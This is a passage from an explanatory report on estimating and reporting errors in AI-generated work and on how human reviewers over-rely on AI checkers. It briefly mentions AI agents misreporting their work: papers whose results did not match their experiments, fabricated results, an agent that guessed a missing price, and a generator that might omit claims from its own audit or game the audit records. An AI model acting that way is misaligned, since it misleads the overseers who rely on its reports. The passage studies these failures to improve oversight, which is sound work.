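which gives 16.7 here and still works when the lists have nothing in common. Software engineers have applied capture-recapture to inspections since 1992, according to Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*.

The formula assumes that the checkers find errors independently. If they tend to find the same errors, the estimate will be too low. Suppose a report has 50 errors and two checkers each find 35.

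| | Independent misses | Misses with a correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both find | 24.5 | 28.6 |
| Errors at least one finds | 45.5 | 41.4 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 42.8 |
| Estimated errors that both missed | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Actual errors that both missed | 4.5 | 8.6 |

The correlation of 0.39, the average for Kohli's AI judges, makes the lists overlap more, so the formula overestimates recall. The reader would expect one or two remaining errors when there are eight or nine. Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease registries, because the same hospital doctors often report to several of them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends using at least three sources, so that researchers can test for dependence, but only one of the studies it reviewed had used three.

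False alarms make the estimate too high, because they lengthen each checker's list but seldom appear on both. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, and two checkers each flag 130 claims, 35 of them real errors. If their flags are independent among the wrong claims and among the correct ones, about 34 claims will be on both lists. The formula then gives 130 × 130 / 34, or almost 500 errors instead of 50. A person therefore has to confirm the findings before anyone counts them.

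Replacing one checker with a random sample solves the independence problem, because the other checker's flags have no effect on which claims are sampled. If a reviewer reads 200 claims chosen at random from all 1,000, the sample should contain 10 errors, 7 of them already flagged, and the formula gives 35 × 10 / 7 = 50 errors in total. Public-health researchers call such a sample an anchor stream, as *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) notes that the sample can also leave out people who have already been tested. For AI work, that means sampling only the unflagged claims.

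If no human reads the work, comparing two checkers' verdicts can establish only the minimum number of mistakes they made. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that at least one of two judges is wrong when they disagree, but both may be wrong even when they agree. In his example, two judges gave different verdicts on 9 of 25 comparisons, so at least one of them must have been wrong five times or more.

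### Correcting many machine labels with a few human ones

Sometimes there are too many flagged items for people to read, and the aim is only to know the overall error rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure how far an AI reviewer's results are off, then corrects the total:

error rate = AI's rate on all items − (AI's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample).

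Suppose an AI reviewer marks 13% of 10,000 claims as wrong. People check a separate random sample of 400 similar claims and find 24 errors (6%), while the AI reviewer marks 56 of the 400 (14%). The reviewer overstates the error rate in the sample by 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 claims is 13% − 8% = 5%. This is lower than the 6% from the human labels alone because the sample happened to contain slightly more claims that the reviewer marks as wrong (14% rather than 13%).

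The method doesn't always improve the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the estimate's variance. The next table uses that formula to show the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) for 400 human labels, 10,000 machine labels and a true error rate of 5%.

| Method | AI reviewer with 70% recall and 10% false alarms | AI reviewer with 90% recall and 1% false alarms |
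|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.09 points | 1.09 points |
| Full correction | 1.64 points | 0.64 points |
| Correction with the best weight | 1.01 points | 0.59 points |

Adding the weaker AI reviewer's labels makes the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. This reviewer disagrees with people on 11% of items, more than twice the share that are wrong, so measuring its bias adds more noise than its labels remove. A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. With the best weight, the weaker reviewer improves the estimate slightly, and the better one makes an estimate from 400 human labels about as precise as one from 1,340 human labels alone.

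*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the method can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few human labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. With an error rate of 5%, 15 labeled items would usually include at most one error, so a team checking mostly correct work needs many more. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the approach to search rankings, where people label individual documents but each score covers a whole query.

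Ham and colleagues go further and let the system decide for each item whether to ask an AI model, a person or both, and when to stop. In their simulations, this approach cost up to 39% less than using only AI or only people, whichever was cheaper. The saving was largest when human review was neither very cheap nor very expensive. None of these methods shows which items are wrong, so they can help people make a decision about a whole batch but not correct the errors in it.

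### Auditing a verifier with altered cases

Programs that automatically accept or reject work need the same scrutiny. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*, asked AI agents to write programs that reproduce the behaviour of existing scientific software. A verifier compares each program's output with that of the original software. To test the verifier, the researchers altered correct outputs, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that made them wrong.

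| Test | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used to adjust the verifier | 0 of 28,808 | 0 of 7,065 |
| New cases, after the researchers had fixed its settings | 3 of 800 (0.4%) | 6 of 400 (1.5%) |
| 200 of the new cases, with people deciding what was correct | 2 of 100 (2%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |

The perfect score is weak evidence, because Li and colleagues had used those cases to improve the verifier. For the last row, two people judged each output without seeing its intended label or the verifier's decision. They agreed on 192 of the 200, and a further ruling settled the rest. The final judgements differed from the intended label in 4 cases, so the altered cases contained some mistakes too.

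The average also hides a large difference between kinds of work. The verifier rejected 6 of the 24 correct three-dimensional shapes and none of the 376 other correct outputs.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) instead audited its verifiers' decisions on real AI answers. The verifiers test whether a proposed counterexample disproves a mathematical statement. One of the researchers judged 177 answers and agreed with 99 of the verifiers' 101 acceptances and 74 of their 76 rejections. With only one judge, the audit can't show how often a second would have disagreed. In one of the two disputed rejections, the statement was true and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed.

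The error rates in both audits are about 2%, but they measure different things. In Li and colleagues' human-judged cases, the verifier accepted 2% of wrong outputs, whereas in Zouak and colleagues' audit, 2% of accepted answers were wrong. To see how these rates can differ, suppose only 20 of 100 attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts 98% of correct attempts and 2% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 19.6 correct attempts and 1.6 wrong ones, so 7.5% of what it accepts is wrong. This mixture is plausible because Li and colleagues' main agent passed only 22.8% of tasks on its first attempt. The real share of wrong acceptances may be lower, because many failed attempts are easier to recognize than a slightly altered output.

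Human judges should not rely on the generator's explanations either. In an early audit, Nguyen and Bagci let an AI auditor read the programs that agents had supplied for their numbers. A blind repeat of the audit reached a different verdict on 17 of the 40 errors the auditor had reported. In about 10 of these, the first auditor had followed a program that calculated the wrong quantity. People who sample unflagged items should likewise work from the evidence, preferably with some flagged items mixed in so that they can't assume everything has passed.

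### When to sample again

An estimate applies to one combination of generator, task and checker, and a change to any of them can invalidate it.

A new generator may make different errors, and the differences between planted and real bugs show how much a checker's recall depends on the source of the errors. A new type of task can matter just as much. In Li and colleagues' audit, the verifier rejected some correct shapes, but someone who had sampled only tables and text would have concluded that it never rejected correct work.

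Changing the checker is the easiest of the three to overlook. Mahmud's 12 reviewers missed between 0% and 26.3% of the same bugs, so replacing one model with another can substantially change what remains unflagged. Smaller changes matter too. Requiring the explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three of the models.

Some changes are unannounced, so it makes sense to keep sampling between the known ones. Reading 20 unflagged claims a week produces a sample of 200 in ten weeks and gives some early warning of a change. If 1.7% of unflagged claims are wrong, a week's sample has a 29% chance of containing at least one error. If the rate jumps to 10%, the chance rises to 88%. After a known change, the count has to restart from zero, because claims that passed under the old arrangement aren't evidence about the new one.

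## What a failure report must contain

Readers can use an estimated error rate only if they know which version of the work it describes and which standard the checker applied. They also need enough evidence to test the findings themselves, because the people who ran the check may have made mistakes or may have an interest in the result.

### The parts of the report

| Part | What it contains | What goes wrong without it |
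|---|---|---|
| Version examined | An identifier that changes whenever the work changes | Someone edits the work after the check, and the old pass seems to cover the new text |
| Standard | The dated specification and the rules the checker received | Readers can't tell whether the work passed a strict standard or a lenient one |
| Checker | Models, programs and settings, grades for independence, measured recall and false-alarm rate | A drop in findings looks like better work when the checker has become worse |
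| Findings | Location, evidence, severity and steps to reproduce each one | The reviewer has to repeat the search, and nobody can confirm that a repair worked |
| What nobody checked | Excluded items, files the checker only partly read, requirements without evidence | Readers assume that everything not mentioned passed |
| Residual error rate | The estimate, its margin and the sample behind it | Readers assume that correcting the listed findings removes every error |
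| Attempts | The number of earlier versions that failed | A pass on the tenth attempt looks like a pass on the first |
| Acceptance | Who accepted the work, when, and with which findings still open | Nobody is responsible for the decision, and each person can assume that someone else made it |

Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, want auditors to declare their standard in advance, including what they are testing, which evidence they will accept and how much risk they will tolerate. If two auditors then disagree, readers can see whether they applied different standards or reached different conclusions under the same one.

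Ghanem and Al-Bander require a record of the configuration that was actually running, not just the names of the checker's components, because a program can silently load only some of its rules. In their protocol, AI systems can gather evidence and suggest findings, but a named person with the authority to withhold approval must sign the opinion.

### A complete finding

Qian and Ge give an invented example of a claim that is wrong even though all its numbers match their sources. An AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics benchmark, 5.8 points above a baseline of 52.3. Both scores match the logs, but the configuration files show that they come from different test sets. A reviewer who reruns the method will get 58.1 again and miss the problem. In the example, comparing the two configurations takes about three seconds, while rerunning the method takes about 40 minutes.

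The comparison therefore has to be a separate item with its own evidence. The sample finding below describes a similar fault in an invented, longer version of the bicycle-sharing report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | F-017, in report version `7c1e…` |
| Location | Claim 412, page 31: "New stations average 96 trips a day, compared with 60 at older stations" |
| Requirement | Specification version 3, rule 8: comparisons must cover the same period |
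| Problem | The figure for new stations covers June to August, but the figure for older stations covers the whole year |
| Evidence | The dates in `new.csv` and `old.csv`. From June to August, older stations averaged 91 trips a day |
| Severity | High. The new stations' advantage falls from 60% to 5%, and the recommendation to build 40 more depends on it |
| Status | Verified by code: the different periods and the figure of 91. Raised by the AI reviewer: the recommendation no longer follows |
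| To reproduce | Run `compare.py` on trip records `a94f…` for 1 June to 31 August 2025. The output should be 96 and 91 |
| Not checked | Whether the new stations are in busier districts |
| Decision | Open. The head of transport planning decides |

The reproduction steps also let anyone check the repair by running the same comparison on the corrected passage and seeing whether the new figures match.

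### Verified and raised findings

The status field uses two terms from CrossAudit, the checking system that Dong studied. A finding is "verified" if code produced it and can reproduce it, and "raised" if an AI model reported it and nobody has reproduced it yet. One finding can contain both kinds of statement, as the sample does. A program can compare dates and recalculate an average, but whether the city should still build the stations is a matter of judgement.

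In CrossAudit, any failed program check blocks the work. If only the AI reviewer reports a serious problem, the project's settings determine whether the work is blocked or sent to a person. Blocked work goes back to the generator, by default for up to three rounds of revision. Before accepting a revision, CrossAudit rejects edits outside the part under review and alerts the AI reviewer to suspicious repairs, such as a deleted test condition.

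"Verified" means code can reproduce the result, not that the problem is important or the rule behind it is right. Findings that were only raised can also be correct, as Dong's fabricated results showed, so the report should keep both kinds and label each finding as verified or raised. It should also disclose when an AI model wrote the test that "verified" a finding.

### A summary for the human reviewer

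The full report may have hundreds of entries, so the reviewer needs a page that lists the most valuable checks first. This sample uses the earlier figures of 1,000 claims, 130 of them flagged, and a reviewer with two hours.

> **Bicycle-sharing report, version `7c1e…`: not ready to accept**
>
> Please check these 40 claims, in this order:
>
> 1. Claim 412 (page 31), which compares new and older stations using different months. Correcting it cuts the new stations' advantage from 60% to 5%, which may undermine the recommendation to build 40 more. Code has verified the figures.
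> 2. The other 9 flagged figures behind the recommendation, which the AI reviewer raised and nobody has verified.
> 3. The first 30 flagged supporting figures on the attached list, about one in four of which is probably wrong.
>
> You won't have time for the other 90 flagged claims, which probably contain 26 or 27 errors, mostly in background details.
>
> The checker did not flag 870 claims. Another reviewer read 200 of them at random and corrected 3 errors. The remaining 670 probably contain about 10 more, but could contain as many as 35.
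>
> Nobody has checked 12 further claims, because the checker couldn't open the maintenance records they rely on.
>
> After your review, about 38 of the 1,000 claims will probably still be wrong (range 28 to 63).

The last line combines about 28 errors among the flagged claims and 10 among the unflagged ones. It assumes that the reviewer corrects claim 412 and repairs 80% of the errors in the other claims they open. The range covers only sampling uncertainty for the unflagged claims, so it would be too narrow if the checker's probabilities for the flagged claims were wrong. A fuller report would state these assumptions next to the estimate.

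The summary shows that two hours is not enough to make the whole report reliable. The reviewer could ask for more time, delete the background details or accept only the recommendation and the figures that support it. The summary's order and wording can also influence the reviewer's judgement, so the complete list of findings should be easy to open.

### How a receipt protects the record

A reader who distrusts whoever ran the check may suspect that someone changed the findings afterwards. A cryptographic digest, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can expose such a change because even a tiny edit produces a completely different code. With the common method SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins `2cf24dba` and that of "Hello" begins `185f8db3`. Anyone can calculate a digest, but finding two different files with the same SHA-256 digest is practically impossible.

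When work passes, CrossAudit issues a receipt that links the verdict to the version of the work, the version of the rules and a digest of all the findings with their status. The work and rules are stored in Git, which gives each saved version an identifier calculated from its contents. An outsider can check the receipt in five steps.

1. Get a copy of the receipt that the operator could not have replaced, such as one the customer received on the day of the check.
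2. Download the work and the rules, recalculate their identifiers and compare them with the receipt.
3. Recalculate the digest of the findings, using the same order and format, and compare that too.
4. Apply the published rule for reaching a verdict and confirm that these findings lead to the same one.
5. Rerun the program checks and compare their results with the verified findings.

Rerunning the AI reviewer would be a new check rather than a test of the receipt, because the reviewer can report different problems on each run.

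The first step matters because an operator who controls all the records can delete a finding, then calculate a new digest and issue a new receipt so that everything still matches. A signature helps only if the operator can't produce it. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an AI agent signs a record whenever it uses a tool for the agent. The model can't forge a record of a search that never happened, because it has no access to the signing key. But this kind of signature uses the same secret key for signing and checking, so an operator who holds the key could still forge one. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the party on the receiving end of an agent's action, such as the airline in a flight booking, attest to the receipt instead.

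If every step succeeds, the outsider knows that nobody has altered the work, rules or findings since the date of the receipt, and that the verdict follows from those findings. The verdict may still be wrong, because the receipt would be just as valid if the checker had missed the error in claim 412. The operator could also have run the check ten times and kept only the pass. The outsider could detect this only if the operator had logged every run with an outside party before knowing the result.

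A valid digest may also cover only part of a file. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of 3,413 public web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because its program might not have read them completely. In 74 of those cases, the program had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its size limit. Under their protocol, a record that doesn't declare its scope can support conclusions only about the part the program read, however secure the record is. They also want each report to give the share of its important records that declare their scope.

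### When the generator organizes its own audit

Qian and Ge warn that the system under audit often produces the material auditors use to check it. It may write the list of claims, choose the citations and explain how it reached its results. Business records can contain mistakes too, but people don't usually tailor them to pass an audit. AI agents have also written papers whose results didn't match their own experimental output, so auditors can't rely on a tidy trail of evidence alone.

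Suppose the generator of the bicycle report also lists its claims for the checker. It lists "96 trips a day" and "60 trips a day", each with the correct source, but leaves out the comparison between them. Both listed claims pass, but the error that matters is in the comparison, which the checker is never asked to check. The generator might have left it out by accident, out of a habit that training rewarded, or deliberately. Qian and Ge point out that only deliberate failures require any conflict of interest between the generator and the auditor.

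A separate program or model should therefore make its own list of the claims in the finished text, and a person should compare a sample of passages with that list. The software that runs the generator, rather than the generator itself, should record tool calls and test results. These precautions add to the effort of checking, which Qian and Ge divide into making work checkable, carrying out the checks and finding out whether the checks are reliable. A generator that supplies a neat list of claims reduces the first kind of effort but may increase the third.

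Qian and Ge's paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't show how well such measures work. It proposes comparing audits with and without structured evidence, using planted faults, natural faults and sound work. They also accept that a generator could learn to game the new records, in which case the same problem would arise with the records.

### Reports that people and AI write together

AI can also draft the findings, which saves time but makes it harder to tell what a person has judged. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. One AI agent suggested messages to try, another labelled possible failures, and a third drafted the report. The students made the final decisions.

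The students submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. The median report was 52 words with AI help and 16 without. The labelling agent flagged 275 of the 310 assisted exchanges, and the student's record had the same category of failure in 264 of those (96%). But the students counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successful. A matching category is therefore weak evidence that a student independently decided that the chatbot had failed.

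The average success rate rose from 4.0% without AI help to 14.2% with it. The students judged success themselves, so the AI may have helped them find more failures, persuaded them to count more responses as failures, or both. Nobody independently judged the conversations, so the study also can't show how many of the unedited reports were wrong.

Park and colleagues then interviewed four professionals who evaluate AI systems. The professionals wanted to know what the auditors had covered and whether they could replay a successful attack after a repair. They also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents, since an outdated agent might miss new kinds of attack. The paper recommends recording which parts an agent wrote, what the person accepted or changed, and the versions of both the target and the auditing agents. Without a record of the versions, a reader could mistake a change in the agent that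 labels failures for a real fall in their number.

In the sample finding, such a record would show that an AI model wrote the description, a program calculated the figure of 91, and a named person confirmed the severity. If that person only accepted the model's rating, the record should show that instead. When the person and the AI disagree, the report should keep both judgements, as the dashboard in this study does.

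### What the EU AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

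The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets people oversee an AI system effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. At least two competent people must separately confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

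Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets their starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

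Most AI-written reports and code changes will fall outside these rules, because using AI to produce something doesn't make it high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the two articles require less than the report described here. They don't require an estimate of remaining errors or a list of what nobody checked, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that Article 12 doesn't require tamper-evident logs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls also miss failures in how people delegate work to AI and oversee it. For example, a log may show that a reviewer clicked "accept" but not whether they had opened the evidence.

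## How people use the checker's report

A reviewer can get an accurate report and still make a bad decision with it. Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong verdict, and omission errors, in which the reviewer misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of both from aviation and other monitoring work, and evidence that the bias persists with AI. The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

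### Accepting a wrong verdict

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested classification that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
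|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The table doesn't show how they would have done without suggestions, so the gap includes the help from correct suggestions as well as the harm from wrong ones. Other evidence suggests the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy below its baseline.

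Automation bias may be weaker in ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of it when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when online workers judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Online workers often earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to check carefully. But expertise doesn't always prevent automation bias, since Dratsch's radiologists were also experts.

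In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures. Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. These workers accepted more wrong figures, a result that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* emphasizes. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others).

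The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to object but no less accurate. That reluctance is a problem wherever a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, so rejecting an item should take no more effort than accepting it.

Workers' accuracy depended heavily on the type of error. They caught 82% of the errors in spelling or digits and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the task's rules. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptical workers did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

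### Missing what nobody flagged

People can miss most of the errors in a fluent draft. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians who reviewed the messages caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions.

That result shows how much reviewers miss, but not how much more they miss because a checker has raised no objection. To measure that increase, researchers would have to compare people who see a checker's report with people who review the same work without one.

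Human review can also work well. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians who were present at an appointment already know much of what the notes should contain, which may partly explain this result. Someone reviewing an AI-written report usually has no such memory to compare it with.

Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to find errors themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. This is only one study, but a similar decline among reviewers would make them worse at finding the errors their checker misses.

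### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when there are few to find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. When cancerous cells were more common, the students missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

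At 10%, taking the majority view of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts when most voters are wrong.

The effect is a particular concern for the random sample of unflagged items. In the 1,000-claim example, 27% of the flagged claims are wrong, but only 1.7% of the unflagged ones are. A reviewer who reads 200 unflagged claims is looking for three or four errors. A reviewer who misses half of them will estimate that the whole unflagged pile contains 7 or 8 errors, when it contains 15. People who read reports may not miss errors at the same rate as the students, but any similar tendency would make the work look better than it is.

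### After many false alarms

Trębacz and colleagues favoured precision over recall because of the risk that people would stop using a checker. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly people lose trust, although it studied a generator's errors, not a checker's. In the experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

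| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward if the tool kept failing at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is 50 cents times the success rate, assuming that participants write adequate instructions for the tool. Bids fell as failures increased, but by less than the tool's expected value did. Failures on easy diagrams didn't lower the bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

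If people react the same way to a checker's false alarms, they will use the checker less, though perhaps still enough for it to be useful. Ignoring trivial flags can also be sensible. But when only about one flag in fifteen is real, as in the earlier example with 10 errors in 1,000 items, a reviewer who has dismissed fourteen false alarms may dismiss the real error too. Listing the reproduced findings separately gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading them.

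### The DeepMind fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how to divide work between people and an AI checker. It used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini chatbot. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority view was the answer key.

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for the task. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted answers. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of answers that agreed with it became the confidence score. The human raters were online workers without special training in fact-checking.

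| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| People, individually | 75.1% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority vote, which is still below the AI's accuracy.

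People judged the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI judged only 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority vote of unaided people was correct on 71.3%. These sentences made up 15% of the total, so the improvement of 10.8 percentage points raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so a new set might show a smaller gain.

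Practice, rather than the evidence, could explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The raters who saw the evidence took part later, and some had already practised in earlier rounds. In a further round, with raters who had more practice, the combined system was 90.3% accurate without the evidence and 90.5% with it.

### Why the AI's verdict misled people

A fairer test of the evidence comes from ten groups of about 72 raters each, who all worked over the same period. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The next table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

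| What raters saw | All sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. With the full output, people did much better where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent this over-reliance. Showing the overall verdict and the confidence score without the reasoning also caused over-reliance, although the effect of the verdict alone was not statistically significant.

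Jain and colleagues suggest that search results and evidence make people analyse the question themselves, whereas the AI's conclusions lead them towards its answer. The sources can also be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. This explanation fits the results, but the study did not measure how people reasoned.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that search results and quotations help. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quotations significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Nine comparisons would fairly often produce at least one result that strong by chance, even if no kind of help had any effect.

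Another group saw two full AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. They showed no over-reliance, but their accuracy was only 64.9%. Jain and colleagues think many may have ignored the long text. Paying people a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

### Why the help stopped working

By the last round, the raters' individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the low-confidence ones. Search results and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full output with confidence scores reduced accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%.

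A likely reason is that practised raters could find good sources themselves, so the AI's evidence added little. Following its verdict could also lower their accuracy more. On the low-confidence sentences, someone who always accepted the verdict would be right 60.5% of the time, about 7 points below the unaided raters in the earlier round and almost 14 points below the practised raters.

Sending low-confidence sentences to people still gave better results than using the AI alone, so the benefit of dividing the work lasted longer than the benefit of the help people were given. A team that measures how much a report's layout helps new reviewers should measure it again once those reviewers have experience.

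### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

An AI agent's work is harder to review, because a person may have to check dozens of steps as well as the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 technology workers in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for an AI agent that can browse the web and run code.

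In the first study, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited text and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The list also took the longest to review. The comparison is rough because each design came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

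For the third study, the researchers built a display based on the list of requirements. It marked each requirement with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant steps and screenshots. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
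| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements. Participants rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, but the study is too small to rule out chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is slightly better supported, though the lower end of its confidence interval is barely above zero.

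The check marks may have caused some of that confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the list by hand from the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a check mark. An independent checker would avoid that problem, but the study didn't test one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

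### Remedies and what they cost

A team can stop the checker's verdict from influencing reviewers by withholding it until they have recorded their own. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that measures that force people to think first reduce over-reliance, but that people like them less. Reviewers also have to work out each item from scratch, which takes up time the report was meant to save. A team can limit the extra work by using this method only for the items where a mistake would do the most harm. Reviewers can guess the verdict if every item in the batch has a flag, so the batch should include some unflagged items.

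*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a measure of automation bias that counts how often a person starts with the right answer and switches to the system's wrong one. A team can calculate this for its own reviewers if it records their judgements before and after they see the checker's report.

Requiring people to approve an AI's work is a weaker check than requiring them to make a judgement about it. Islam and colleagues had 63 people try an AI system for literature reviews that stopped for human approval at three points. Afterwards, 35% of them reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. These were survey answers after about 15 minutes of use, so they don't show that people would skip the checks. They do suggest that requiring approval doesn't guarantee a careful reading.

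Showing evidence without a verdict also has drawbacks. In the DeepMind study, every form of help slowed people down, and evidence slowed them more than some other forms did. On the low-confidence sentences, people also did worse without the verdict when the AI was right (79.3% against 86% with the full output), though they did better when it was wrong (64.0% against 45%). If people always responded this way, the full output would be the better choice once the AI was right about more than roughly 74% of the items shown.

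In the earlier example of a checker that reproduces some of its findings, 93% of the reproduced findings were real, compared with 27% of all flags. By this calculation, the report should show the verdict for reproduced findings and start with the evidence for the rest. The threshold will differ for other tasks and reviewers.

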